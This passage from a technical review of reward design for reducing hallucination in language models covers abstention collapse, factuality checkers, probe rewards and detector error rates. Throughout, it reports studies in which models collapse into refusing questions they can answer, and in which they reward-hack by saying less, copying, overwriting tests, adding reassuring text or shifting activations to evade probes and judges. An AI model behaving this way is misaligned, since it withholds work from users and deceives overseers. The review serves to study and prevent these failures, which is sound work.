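where k is the strength of the anchor. Both expressions contain a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. The reward and the anchor then both have about 2,500 times less effect, apart from the change in v itself. A model that has stopped answering gets almost no push to start again, even on a question it would always get right, because it almost never tries an answer that could earn the reward.

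The anchor's penalty for refusing everything is also limited. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, the divergence at total refusal is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With an anchor strength of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.02 points per question. A model that answers everything with 30% accuracy loses 0.4 points per question at λ = 1, so it would score better by refusing everything, even after the anchor's penalty. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, would make the penalty grow without limit as the model stopped answering, but this isn't the standard method.

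Che and colleagues show that, in the class of models they analyse, collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average, which means that average accuracy is below the threshold λ/(1 + λ).
- The model decides whether to answer using a signal with a limited range that all questions share. Pushing it to abstain on questions it gets wrong then also makes it abstain on questions it gets right.
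- The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training.

If each question had its own gate, the model would learn to answer the questions it knows and abstain on the rest, apart from borderline cases. Removing either of the other conditions would also prevent the collapse.

The average-accuracy condition fits the results that Jha and colleagues got with medical questions, where Granite collapsed only at thresholds above its average accuracy.

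In the theory, the average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero as the model gives fewer answers. A collapse can therefore look like steady improvement to a developer who watches only the reward, so developers also need to monitor the share of questions the model answers.

### How group normalisation can erase the penalty

Once answers become rare, group normalisation also changes the penalty itself. Suppose seven of eight replies are abstentions and one is a wrong answer that costs λ. The average reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is

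(−7λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7

for any λ above 0. A single correct answer among seven abstentions would have an advantage of +√7. The average push towards answering is therefore proportional to q − (1 − q), which is positive whenever q is above 50%. Whatever penalty the developer chose, the model trains as if λ were 1.

For example, λ = 4.5 should make a model abstain unless it is at least 82% likely to be correct. But if the model has a 70% chance of being correct and answers are rare, training pushes it to answer. Once answers are more common, the penalty works as intended and pushes the model to abstain. These pressures balance when an average of roughly one reply per group is an answer, so the group size, rather than λ, determines how often the model answers such questions.

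A developer can keep the intended penalty by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, but this doesn't prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every reply earned the same reward, a common way to make training more efficient, doesn't prevent it either. Che and colleagues show that discarding these groups changes how many replies each training step needs, but not the expected effect of the reward per reply.

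### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. The first token of each reply had to show whether the model was answering or refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They trained the models without group normalisation, on a mixture of easy and hard questions where a model that answered every question would lose points on average.

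They then measured the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 other questions that it usually got right. In all three training runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. When forced to answer, the model was still correct 94–97% of the time. By step 8,000, the median probability of answering had fallen to 0.00002 or less.

A control run showed that the hard questions caused the collapse. When the team removed the reward signal from those questions and kept everything else the same, the median probability stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient had a size of 0 and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is direct evidence that both forces vanish together. In the control, the reward gradient was 108 at the same step.

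The larger model also collapsed to near total refusal within ten steps, although it had started more cautiously. When allowed to abstain, it had initially answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It kept refusing almost everything for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. By the end, its median probability of answering was 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so it still withheld many answers it knew. This was a single training run, and few developers would keep training a model that long while it refused almost everything.

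### Why TruthRL kept answering

TruthRL used a similar penalty and didn't collapse. Che and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't contradict their theory. TruthRL set λ to 1, so group normalisation could not change its threshold. Its training questions, especially those with retrieved documents, may have been easy enough that answering all of them gained points on average. Where the questions were harder than that, the theory predicts that reward would rise over an ordinary amount of training even while the model was collapsing, so the rising reward isn't evidence against a collapse.

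The explanation based on question difficulty fits TruthRL's results with documents, where Llama answered 60% of the CRAG questions correctly under the binary reward. It fits less well without documents, where the binary-trained models answered nearly every question and got only 43% (Llama) and 35% (Qwen) right, below the 50% threshold. Yet the ternary-trained models still answered 55% (Llama) and 34% (Qwen) of the questions. Either these models could separate the questions they knew from the rest better than the theory assumes, or training ended before the collapse was complete. In KARL's experiments with the same reward, models abstained on 54% to 100% of Natural Questions, depending on the model and batch size, so TruthRL's success may not carry over to other training settings.

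Accuracy can also change during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies models that choose between a reply with a guaranteed reward, such as "I don't know", and an attempt that earns a reward only if a checker accepts it. By the rule in the previous section, attempting is the better choice if the success rate is above a threshold equal to the guaranteed reward divided by the reward for success. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 70.1% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems correctly before training, so if a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" should earn less than 0.70. Across seven combinations of tasks and models, no run that started above the threshold collapsed.

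Some runs that started slightly below the threshold also recovered, because practice raised the success rate before the model stopped attempting answers. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared these runs with runs on logic puzzles where attempts were rewarded at random. The average reward at the start was the same, but improving did not increase it. Every randomly rewarded run that started below the threshold collapsed.

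They recommend starting with a large reward for successful attempts and reducing it once the model has improved. On harder logic puzzles, where a model could earn a smaller guaranteed reward by bluffing, models trained this way gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time in three runs. The same model trained with the lower reward from the start fell to 4–15% and recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps. KARL follows a similar order, first rewarding correct answers and then teaching the model to abstain more.

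More accurate models are less likely to meet the average-accuracy condition at λ = 1, but they can still meet it at higher penalties. Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, so it could have got at most about 88% right if it had answered every question. That is below the 90% threshold at λ = 9, so a model like this would lose points on average by answering everything.

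### Training confidence instead of abstention

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and gives a confidence score. It earns points for correct answers and for accurate confidence, measured by the Brier score, with correctness weighted more heavily. The developer applies a confidence threshold only after training, withholding answers that fall below it. Because the model never abstains during training, it keeps getting feedback on both its answers and its confidence.

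After the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained this way on the same mixture of questions, its confidence passed the threshold on 78–81% of the questions it usually got right, up from 47%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average Brier loss fell from 0.27 to 0.22. At the end of the single run with the larger model, its confidence passed the threshold on 98% of such questions, with 94% accuracy and a loss of 0.05.

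This is promising evidence that the repair works, but it comes from one family of models and short questions chosen to meet the average-accuracy condition. The refusals were also a fixed choice at the first token, so the experiments don't show whether a model that can refuse in its own words collapses in the same way. The confidence scores came from a linear probe on the model's activations, whereas a chatbot would normally have to state its own confidence.

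Damani and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence. Their method, RLCR, uses a reward that gives equal weight to correctness and the Brier score. The model writes its reasoning, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and then states its confidence as a number. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, most of which need facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples.

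The table shows accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The other tasks covered trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tasks | Calibration error on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
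| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tasks, training for correctness alone made calibration worse, while RLCR halved the error. These experiments show that training can improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. They don't test Che and colleagues' theory of collapse, because they included neither an option to abstain nor a KL anchor.

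The RLCR model still answered 38% of the HotpotQA questions wrongly, so RLCR doesn't reduce hallucination until the developer withholds answers below a confidence threshold. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 for the token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness. A strict threshold would therefore withhold many correct answers. The calibration error of 0.21 on other tasks is large enough to make a threshold unreliable on unfamiliar questions. A hospital that wanted to show only answers with at least 95% confidence would first have to check, on its own questions, how often such answers were correct.

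## How can long answers be rewarded when there is no answer key?

A developer can reward a long answer by having a program split it into claims, check each claim and combine the verdicts into one number. Models trained this way usually make fewer false claims, but they also learn to score well without becoming more useful, for example by saying less or drifting to easier subjects. Published designs differ mainly in how they try to prevent this and in how much the checking costs.

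### Why a long answer breaks the three-way reward

A ternary reward classes each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention, but a biography rarely fits just one category. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model Qwen3-8B made about 30 claims per biography, of which about 9 were correct. A biography can also include vague claims ("she was influential") and trivial ones ("she had a career"). Marking the whole text wrong gives no reward for the correct claims, and refusing to write it leaves them out. In *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), applying existing abstention methods to Qwen3-8B cut its score from 66 to 30 on a measure that combines accuracy with detail.

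One alternative is to reward precision, the share of claims that are true. Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was. An answer with two claims, both true, has a precision of 100%. An answer with 20 claims, one of them a wrong date, has a precision of 95%. A reward based on precision alone favours the first answer, even though the second contains 17 more true claims.

More generally, if F of an answer's T claims are true, adding a claim with probability q of being true raises the expected precision only if

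q > F/T

If every claim so far is true, adding another that might be false can lower the reward but cannot raise it. The model's best policy is therefore to state only the fact it is most likely to get right.

A developer could instead give 1 point for each true claim and deduct λ for each false one. The short answer about Curie would then score 2 and the long one 19 − λ, so the long one would score higher unless λ was at least 17. The model should include any claim whose probability of being true is above λ/(1 + λ), which is Chow's threshold applied to each claim. But this reward gives the same credit for "Curie was a scientist" as for her discovery of polonium, so a model could raise its score by adding obvious or irrelevant facts. A reward for long answers therefore has to account for whether true claims are worth making, as well as penalize false ones.

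### Learning from pairs of answers

Early work avoided scoring answers during training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a model write ten biographies of each of 296 people and scored them with FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. For each pair of biographies of the same person, they marked the one with the higher precision as preferred. They then trained the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

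−ln σ(k × [ln(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − ln(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one, p and p₀ are an answer's probabilities under the trained and starting models, and k sets how closely the trained model stays to the starting model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

The standard chat version of Llama-2 7B averaged 19.0 correct and 6.4 wrong claims per biography, while the version tuned for factuality averaged 17.1 correct and 2.0 wrong. For the earlier Llama-1 model, human checkers found that tuning raised the share of correct claims in its biographies from 58% to 85%. The FActScore estimates were 67% and 92%, which overstated both levels but not the improvement.

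FActScore had to check each of the 2,960 training biographies only once. At about $4 each, human checking would have cost nearly $12,000. Tian and colleagues also tried a version without Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1 answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. Llama-2 then averaged 2.1 wrong claims per biography but only 11.3 correct ones.

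Tuning also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 rated the tuned Llama-1 as less conversational on 31 of 40 questions, and some biographies were no longer in chronological order. *FLAME* (2024) reports that this kind of tuning makes models worse at following instructions, and that training on preferences for both factuality and instruction following avoids the problem.

Preferred answers can contain false sentences, and DPO makes these more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore has the model learn only from the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses true-or-false labels to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is less factual.

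These methods take their pairs from the model as it was before training, so the model gets no feedback on the errors it makes later. When Chen, Asai and colleagues compared methods on Qwen3-8B, DPO reduced the share of wrong claims in long answers from 62% to 53%, while two kinds of reinforcement learning reduced it to 41% and 38%.

### Adding terms for detail and relevance

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model writes during training, so the speed of the checker matters. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore, which searches the web for evidence on each claim and originally took about two minutes per answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 questions, with four answers to each. Checking the answers one at a time would have taken 22 days. By running many steps in parallel, they cut the time to under five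 seconds per answer, or 22 hours in total. The checker used 32 graphics processors, as many as the training did.

Their reward is

F/(T + 1) + a × ln(1 + F) + b × W

where F is the number of supported claims and T the total. W is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b control the importance of detail and relevance.

The reward includes a relevance term because a model can raise both precision and detail by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then stated many correct facts about immigration law.

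The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the answer over the original model's answer.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
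| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The detail term was optional. The main model used only precision and relevance, and still made 23% more supported claims than the original. With precision alone, the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40 but the number of supported ones rose, so the model did not limit itself to a few safe facts, as the Curie example suggests it would. The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises short answers. With it, the two-claim answer scores 2/3, or 0.67, and the 20-claim answer 19/21, or 0.90. Without the relevance term, the models added true but less relevant statements, which explains why GPT-4o judged their answers worse.

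The final tests used the original VeriScore with different models from those used in training. This reduces the risk that the model merely learned to satisfy one version of the checker. However, both versions follow the same procedure, and no humans checked the answers.

When a model answers from a source and the reward measures only whether the source supports each sentence, the model can also score well by copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites earlier work on search engines that write answers, in which answers with more precise citations tended to contain more copied text and users found them less useful. The paper's own reward compares individual sentences and gives no credit for copied or empty ones.

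### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a simpler reward, which is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Before training, they save up to ten web pages for each question. The checker, a larger model called Qwen3-32B, then reads the whole answer alongside the eight most relevant passages. Because it doesn't split the answer into claims, training runs two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

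Under this reward, a model can't make up for a false claim by surrounding it with safe ones, as it can under a precision reward. The team also tried rewarding the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, but the model produced true but less relevant statements. When they used a factuality rating from 0 to 10 instead, the model exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles.

"I don't know" also earns 1, because no document contradicts it. The reward alone would therefore give the model no incentive to answer rather than abstain, so the KL anchor has to preserve its answers. Since correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, the anchor should keep their ratio constant as wrong answers disappear. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and wrongly 65%, and abstains 5%. Without the wrong answers, it would be correct 86% of the time and abstain 14%.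 If it had started with 1% correct and 94% wrong, it would abstain 83% of the time.

After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and the share of its attempts that were correct rose from 22% to 40%. In biographies, its average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Its score on a general test of chatbot answers stayed about the same (54.7 before and 53.9 after), while training on the VeriScore precision reward instead lowered it to 42.2 because the model resorted to general statements.

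But the incentive to say less remains. The answer about Curie with one wrong date would earn 0, while the two-claim answer would earn 1. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being true, a 20-claim answer would be error-free only 36% of the time, compared with 90% for a two-claim answer. With an anchor strength of 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers; raising the strength to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B also used 0.001, but the team stopped training if any general benchmark score fell by more than 10%.

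Looking only for contradictions with the saved pages avoids punishing true claims that the pages don't mention, but it also misses false claims that they don't mention, such as an invented hobby.

Luo and colleagues later found a smaller benefit. They trained several models with both the all-or-nothing reward and VeriScore, and scored them on a combination of precision and detail, where detail is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected, capped at 1.

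| | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the original result. If the model kept its correct claims and dropped most of its false ones, its score on biographies should have risen clearly, but it only went from 39.9 to 40.1. Luo and colleagues were comparing these rewards with their own method and may have tuned them less carefully. Still, the benefit seems to depend on the model and the set-up.

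Their own method uses VeriScore only to prepare training examples. It labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps. The model then learns to produce both the labels and the cautious answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B's to 71.8.

### Rewarding what the model already knows

Another way to avoid searching during training is to find out in advance which relevant facts the model can state. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask the starting model each question eight times, extract the claims from its answers and check them against Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and unimportant claims from the supported ones and use the rest as a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train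 a small model that estimates whether a claim is true.

In training, the reward combines three measures:

recall = facts stated correctly / all facts on the checklist

checklist precision = facts stated correctly / (facts stated correctly + facts contradicted)

truthfulness = average score from the small model over all the answer's claims

The preferred weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Suppose the checklist for Marie Curie has 20 facts, the long answer gets 19 of them right and contradicts one, and the small model scores true claims 1 and false ones 0. The long answer then earns 0.95. The two-claim answer has a recall of 0.1 and earns 0.025 + 0.25 + 0.5, or about 0.78. The checklist therefore rewards the model for saying more, but only about facts judged worth including.

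The results for Qwen2.5-14B show that both parts are necessary. Precision and recall were measured on encyclopaedic questions. The last column shows how often a judging model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on another set, LongFact.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.66 | 0.44 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95% |
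| Truthfulness only | 0.37 | 0.72 | 37% |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.55 | 95% |

When rewarded only for truthfulness, the model raised its score by saying less. Rewarding it only on the checklist led to answers that covered slightly more facts but also contained more mistakes. The judging model favored those answers as much as the more accurate ones from the combined reward, so a developer who relied on such preferences would miss the difference in accuracy.

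Computing the factual reward took 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore, with each running in parallel. Per training step, it took 127 seconds, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. Preparing the checklists and the small model took 20 hours, but the faster reward would save that much time after about 78 steps. Later runs can also reuse the checklists.

The method can't teach the model new facts, because the checklist contains only facts the model has already stated at least once. Li and colleagues accept this limit deliberately, since they want the model to honestly express what it has learned.

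### Using probes as the reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced the checker with probes on the model's own activations. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to withdraw or correct its doubtful claims, and the probes supplied most of the reward.

To produce training data for the probes, Gemma wrote up to four long answers to each of about 21,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about five million claims and searched the web twice for each, labelling it unsupported only if both checks agreed. About 23% were unsupported. Gemma then chose whether to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

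The system uses four probes and works as follows:

1. One probe finds names, dates and other checkable claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is hallucinated.
2. If this probability is at least 70%, the model reconsiders the claim in a separate prompt and writes a short correction or retraction, or maintains the claim.
3. A third probe estimates whether a correction fixed the error, and a fourth whether a retraction withdrew the right claim. Their estimates provide the reward.
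4. Reinforcement learning compares 32 attempts at each flagged claim and makes the better ones more likely.

A correction earns up to 0.95, but a retraction earns at most 0.65 because retracting is easier. Maintaining the claim earns 0. The original Gemma also checks that each attempt is readable and specific, and unreadable attempts earn −0.2. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model can't raise its score by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that the probes score incorrectly.

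Hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 new questions, but most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers. When the probes flag a claim, the system generates 32 corrections or retractions, picks one using the reward probes, inserts it into the answer and lets the model continue. In one answer about a court case, the model wrote "actually, let me check that" and replaced a raid on a logging operation with the seizure of company records.

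| Set-up | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model with flagging and inserted corrections | 31% |
| Trained model with flagging, corrections kept separate | 31% |
| Trained model with flagging and inserted corrections, best of 32 | 58% |

The original model's answers averaged 17.5 hallucinations among about 64 claims. Training alone reduced this to 15.8. With the full system, 9.6 remained in the text, but the model corrected or retracted about 3.1 of these. It also wrongly changed about 0.9 true claims, leaving a net total of 7.4. Of the 58-point reduction, 10 points come from the trained model itself, 13 from corrections and retractions, and 35 from the model being more careful in the rest of the answer after these are inserted. The reduction was 31% for the original model, so over half of the benefit is available without reinforcement learning.

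Little of this comes from the model saying less. On its own, the trained model made as many claims as the original, and with inserted corrections it made about 59 per answer. But it learned to give in whenever a probe flagged a claim. The original model stood by 29% to 44% of the true claims that were wrongly flagged, and the trained model stood by almost none, presumably because training never rewarded standing by a claim. This does limited harm here because 85% of the flags were right. The probes still missed 44% of hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those they caught.

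Inserted corrections can also disrupt an answer. Later in the answer about the court case, the model wrote that it wasn't familiar with the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had said. About 3% of answers went wrong this way.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. A company summary, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for the whole 360-step run.

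The comparison counts only the cost of the rewards, but training the probes also required labels from Gemini. Gemini's estimated cost is 3.5 cents per attempted correction or retraction. To train the probes, Gemini had already graded about 660,000 of these and checked claims in batches of ten, over about a million calls. If each call also cost 3.5 cents, the labels would have cost about $58,000, and using the probes would make a single run five to six times cheaper. The saving would grow if the developer reused the probes.

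In an earlier version of the project, the team used Gemma's own written judgements as the reward, and the trained model hallucinated more. Ordinary fine-tuning on the graded corrections and retractions reduced hallucinations by 39% with the full system, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning.

Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and search tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini wrongly rejects a certain kind of true claim, the probes can learn to flag such claims, and removing them will count as an improvement. The team checked some of the labels by hand, but the 58% figure comes from Gemini's grading of a single model. Prasad and colleagues work for Goodfire, which sells interpretability work (the study and use of models' internal signals). Goodfire presents the result as the first demonstration of its plan to use interpretability to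 guide training, so it has a commercial interest in the method's success. Human grading, or a test by another group with a different checker, would provide stronger evidence.

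## How do a detector's mistakes change what the reward teaches?

A detector that misses hallucinations makes guessing more rewarding than the developer intended, and one that flags correct answers makes abstaining more rewarding relative to answering. A developer who knows how often each mistake happens can adjust the penalty to compensate. But the error rates change during training, because the model learns to give the kinds of wrong answer that the detector misses.

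### The confidence threshold with an imperfect detector

Chow's rule assumes that the developer penalises every wrong answer and no right ones. The calculation below extends the rule to a detector that makes mistakes, and is original to this report.

Suppose an unflagged answer earns 1, a flagged answer loses λ and an abstention earns 0. The detector flags a share s of wrong answers and a share f of right ones. If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, the chance that the detector flags it is

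P(flag) = q × f + (1 − q) × s

and the expected reward for answering is

1 − (1 + λ) × P(flag)

Answering beats abstaining when P(flag) is below 1/(1 + λ). As long as s is greater than f, this means that q must be above

q* = (s − 1/(1 + λ)) / (s − f)

With a perfect detector (s = 1, f = 0), q* is λ/(1 + λ), as before. The table shows the threshold when λ = 3.

| Detector | s | f | Average reward if right | Average reward if wrong | Answer when confidence is above |
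|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | −3.0 | 75% |
| Misses half of hallucinations | 50% | 5% | 0.8 | −1.0 | 56% |
| Misses three-quarters of hallucinations | 25% | 5% | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| Sensitive, with many false alarms | 90% | 20% | 0.2 | −2.6 | 93% |

In the third row, a wrong answer earns 1 point three times out of four and loses 3 points the fourth time, so it averages zero points. Any guess with some chance of being right then raises the expected reward, although the developer set the penalty to discourage guesses below 75% confidence.

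False alarms can have the opposite effect. If f is above 1/(1 + λ), the model loses points on average even when it is certain of its answer, so it should refuse everything. Chen and colleagues tested a plain judging model with a false-alarm rate of about 29%. With that detector, a correct answer would lose 0.16 points on average at λ = 3. At λ = 9, the false-alarm rate must be below 10% for any answer to be worth giving. A medical service that wants very cautious answers therefore needs a detector with few false alarms as well as high sensitivity.

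The calculation assumes that the model knows q and picks whichever option has the higher expected reward, and that the detector never flags an abstention. It also leaves out the KL anchor and group normalisation, which can both change how a reward affects training. Its least realistic assumption is that the detector's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that one model-based checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. At λ = 3, training with such a checker would teach a model to refuse hard questions even when it knew the answers.

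### Choosing a penalty to compensate

To get a threshold t from an imperfect detector, the developer needs

λ = 1 / (t × f + (1 − t) × s) − 1

The penalty must rise from 3 to about 5.2 to restore the 75% threshold with the detector that misses half of hallucinations. It must fall to about 1.7 with the sensitive detector that raises many false alarms.

These penalties are right only if the developer knows s and f. Suppose the developer sets λ at 5.2 because f appears to be 5%, but f is really 10%. The threshold is then 84%, and the model withholds many answers it should give. If f is 5% but s is 30% instead of 50%, the threshold drops to 55%.

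Researchers have also tried correcting the training step for known error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, one such method estimates how many answers a rule-based checker wrongly rejects by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second model. With real checkers, the method improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward. The method assumes that mistakes don't depend on the question, so it failed when the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

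### Random mistakes and mistakes a model can learn

The difference s − f also determines how strongly the reward favours right answers over wrong ones. In the table above, the gap between the two average rewards is always (1 + λ)(s − f). In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse group-normalised training with random errors in the reward. They show that a model improves if s − f is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. In their theory, a small positive value slows learning without changing where it ends. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, added random errors to the test results, and found that learning changed direction at s − f = 0, as predicted.

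Their model chooses between right and wrong answers and can't abstain. If a model can abstain, a positive s − f is not enough to teach it to do so. The detector in the third row of the table has an s − f of 0.20, so training would still favour right answers over wrong ones, but it would never teach the model to say "I don't know".

Random errors often do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a 2026 paper on noisy rewards for programming, the best test score during training was 0.892 when the checker passed 5% of bad programs and failed 5% of good ones, and 0.869 when both rates were 30%. Each score came from a single run. Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics almost as well when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

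Errors that follow a pattern are far more dangerous than random ones, because a model can learn the pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the errors.

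A hallucination detector's mistakes are likely to follow patterns. For example, a search-based checker may miss claims that no web page mentions, and a judging model may mark a common misconception as correct.

### Why s and f change during training

A detector's sensitivity, s, can fall during training even if the model learns no new way to evade it. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Half contradict a well-known web page, and the detector catches 90% of those. The other half concern details that no page mentions, and it catches 10% of those, so s is 50% overall. Training mostly removes the kind of error that gets penalized, leaving 5 of the first kind and all 50 of the second. The detector now catches between 9 and 10 of the remaining 55, so s has fallen to 17%, which is low enough that at λ = 3 any guess has a positive expected reward. Flags have dropped by 81%, but hallucinations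 have dropped by only 45%.

The most direct evidence on hallucination comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies of historical figures, rewarding it for the number of facts, the share that were true and overall quality. The model learned to add many facts at the expense of truth. This is reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. The researchers then penalised answers that a probe or a judging model flagged.

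The probe's sensitivity (s) was 68% on the dataset used to train it but only about 30% on the hallucinated biographies that emerged during reinforcement learning, and the penalty didn't reduce hallucination. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, that fall in s would lower the threshold at λ = 3 from 68% to 20%. The model's adaptation may not explain the whole fall, because the team had trained the probe on other data and it might have done worse on these biographies from the start.

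Wong and colleagues observed how a model got past detectors in a programming task, where it had found that it could cheat by overwriting the tests meant to check its code. When a judging model penalised this, the model more often added reassuring text to its cheating answers. Explanations followed the code in 29% of them, up from 5% without the judge. With a probe instead, the model first used kinds of cheating that the probe already missed, and later its activations shifted so that the probe missed more.

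They also compared these detectors with artificial ones that made random mistakes. Artificial detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. A test on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform as a reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion about models trained to score reasoning.

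### Wrong answers that become more persuasive

A judging model with no answer key has to rely partly on whether an answer looks right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics using the models' own verdicts as the reward. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

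In one run, the share of wrong answers the judge caught fell from about 35% to 9%, while the share of correct answers it wrongly flagged stayed near 4%. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before. They were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic, and they were not padded with persuasive language.

Judges that weren't used in training also accepted many of the wrong answers. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of them before training and 92% afterwards. A panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers. Zhou argues that the judges share a tendency to accept plausible answers, so adding more judges doesn't remove the problem.

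Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the model's answer worked much better, cutting the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. The protection lasted when Zhou used this judge as the training reward. However, the judge could work out the arithmetic itself. For obscure facts that it can't work out, such as a stranger's birthday, it would either reject correct answers or need to search for evidence.

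### When a detector held up

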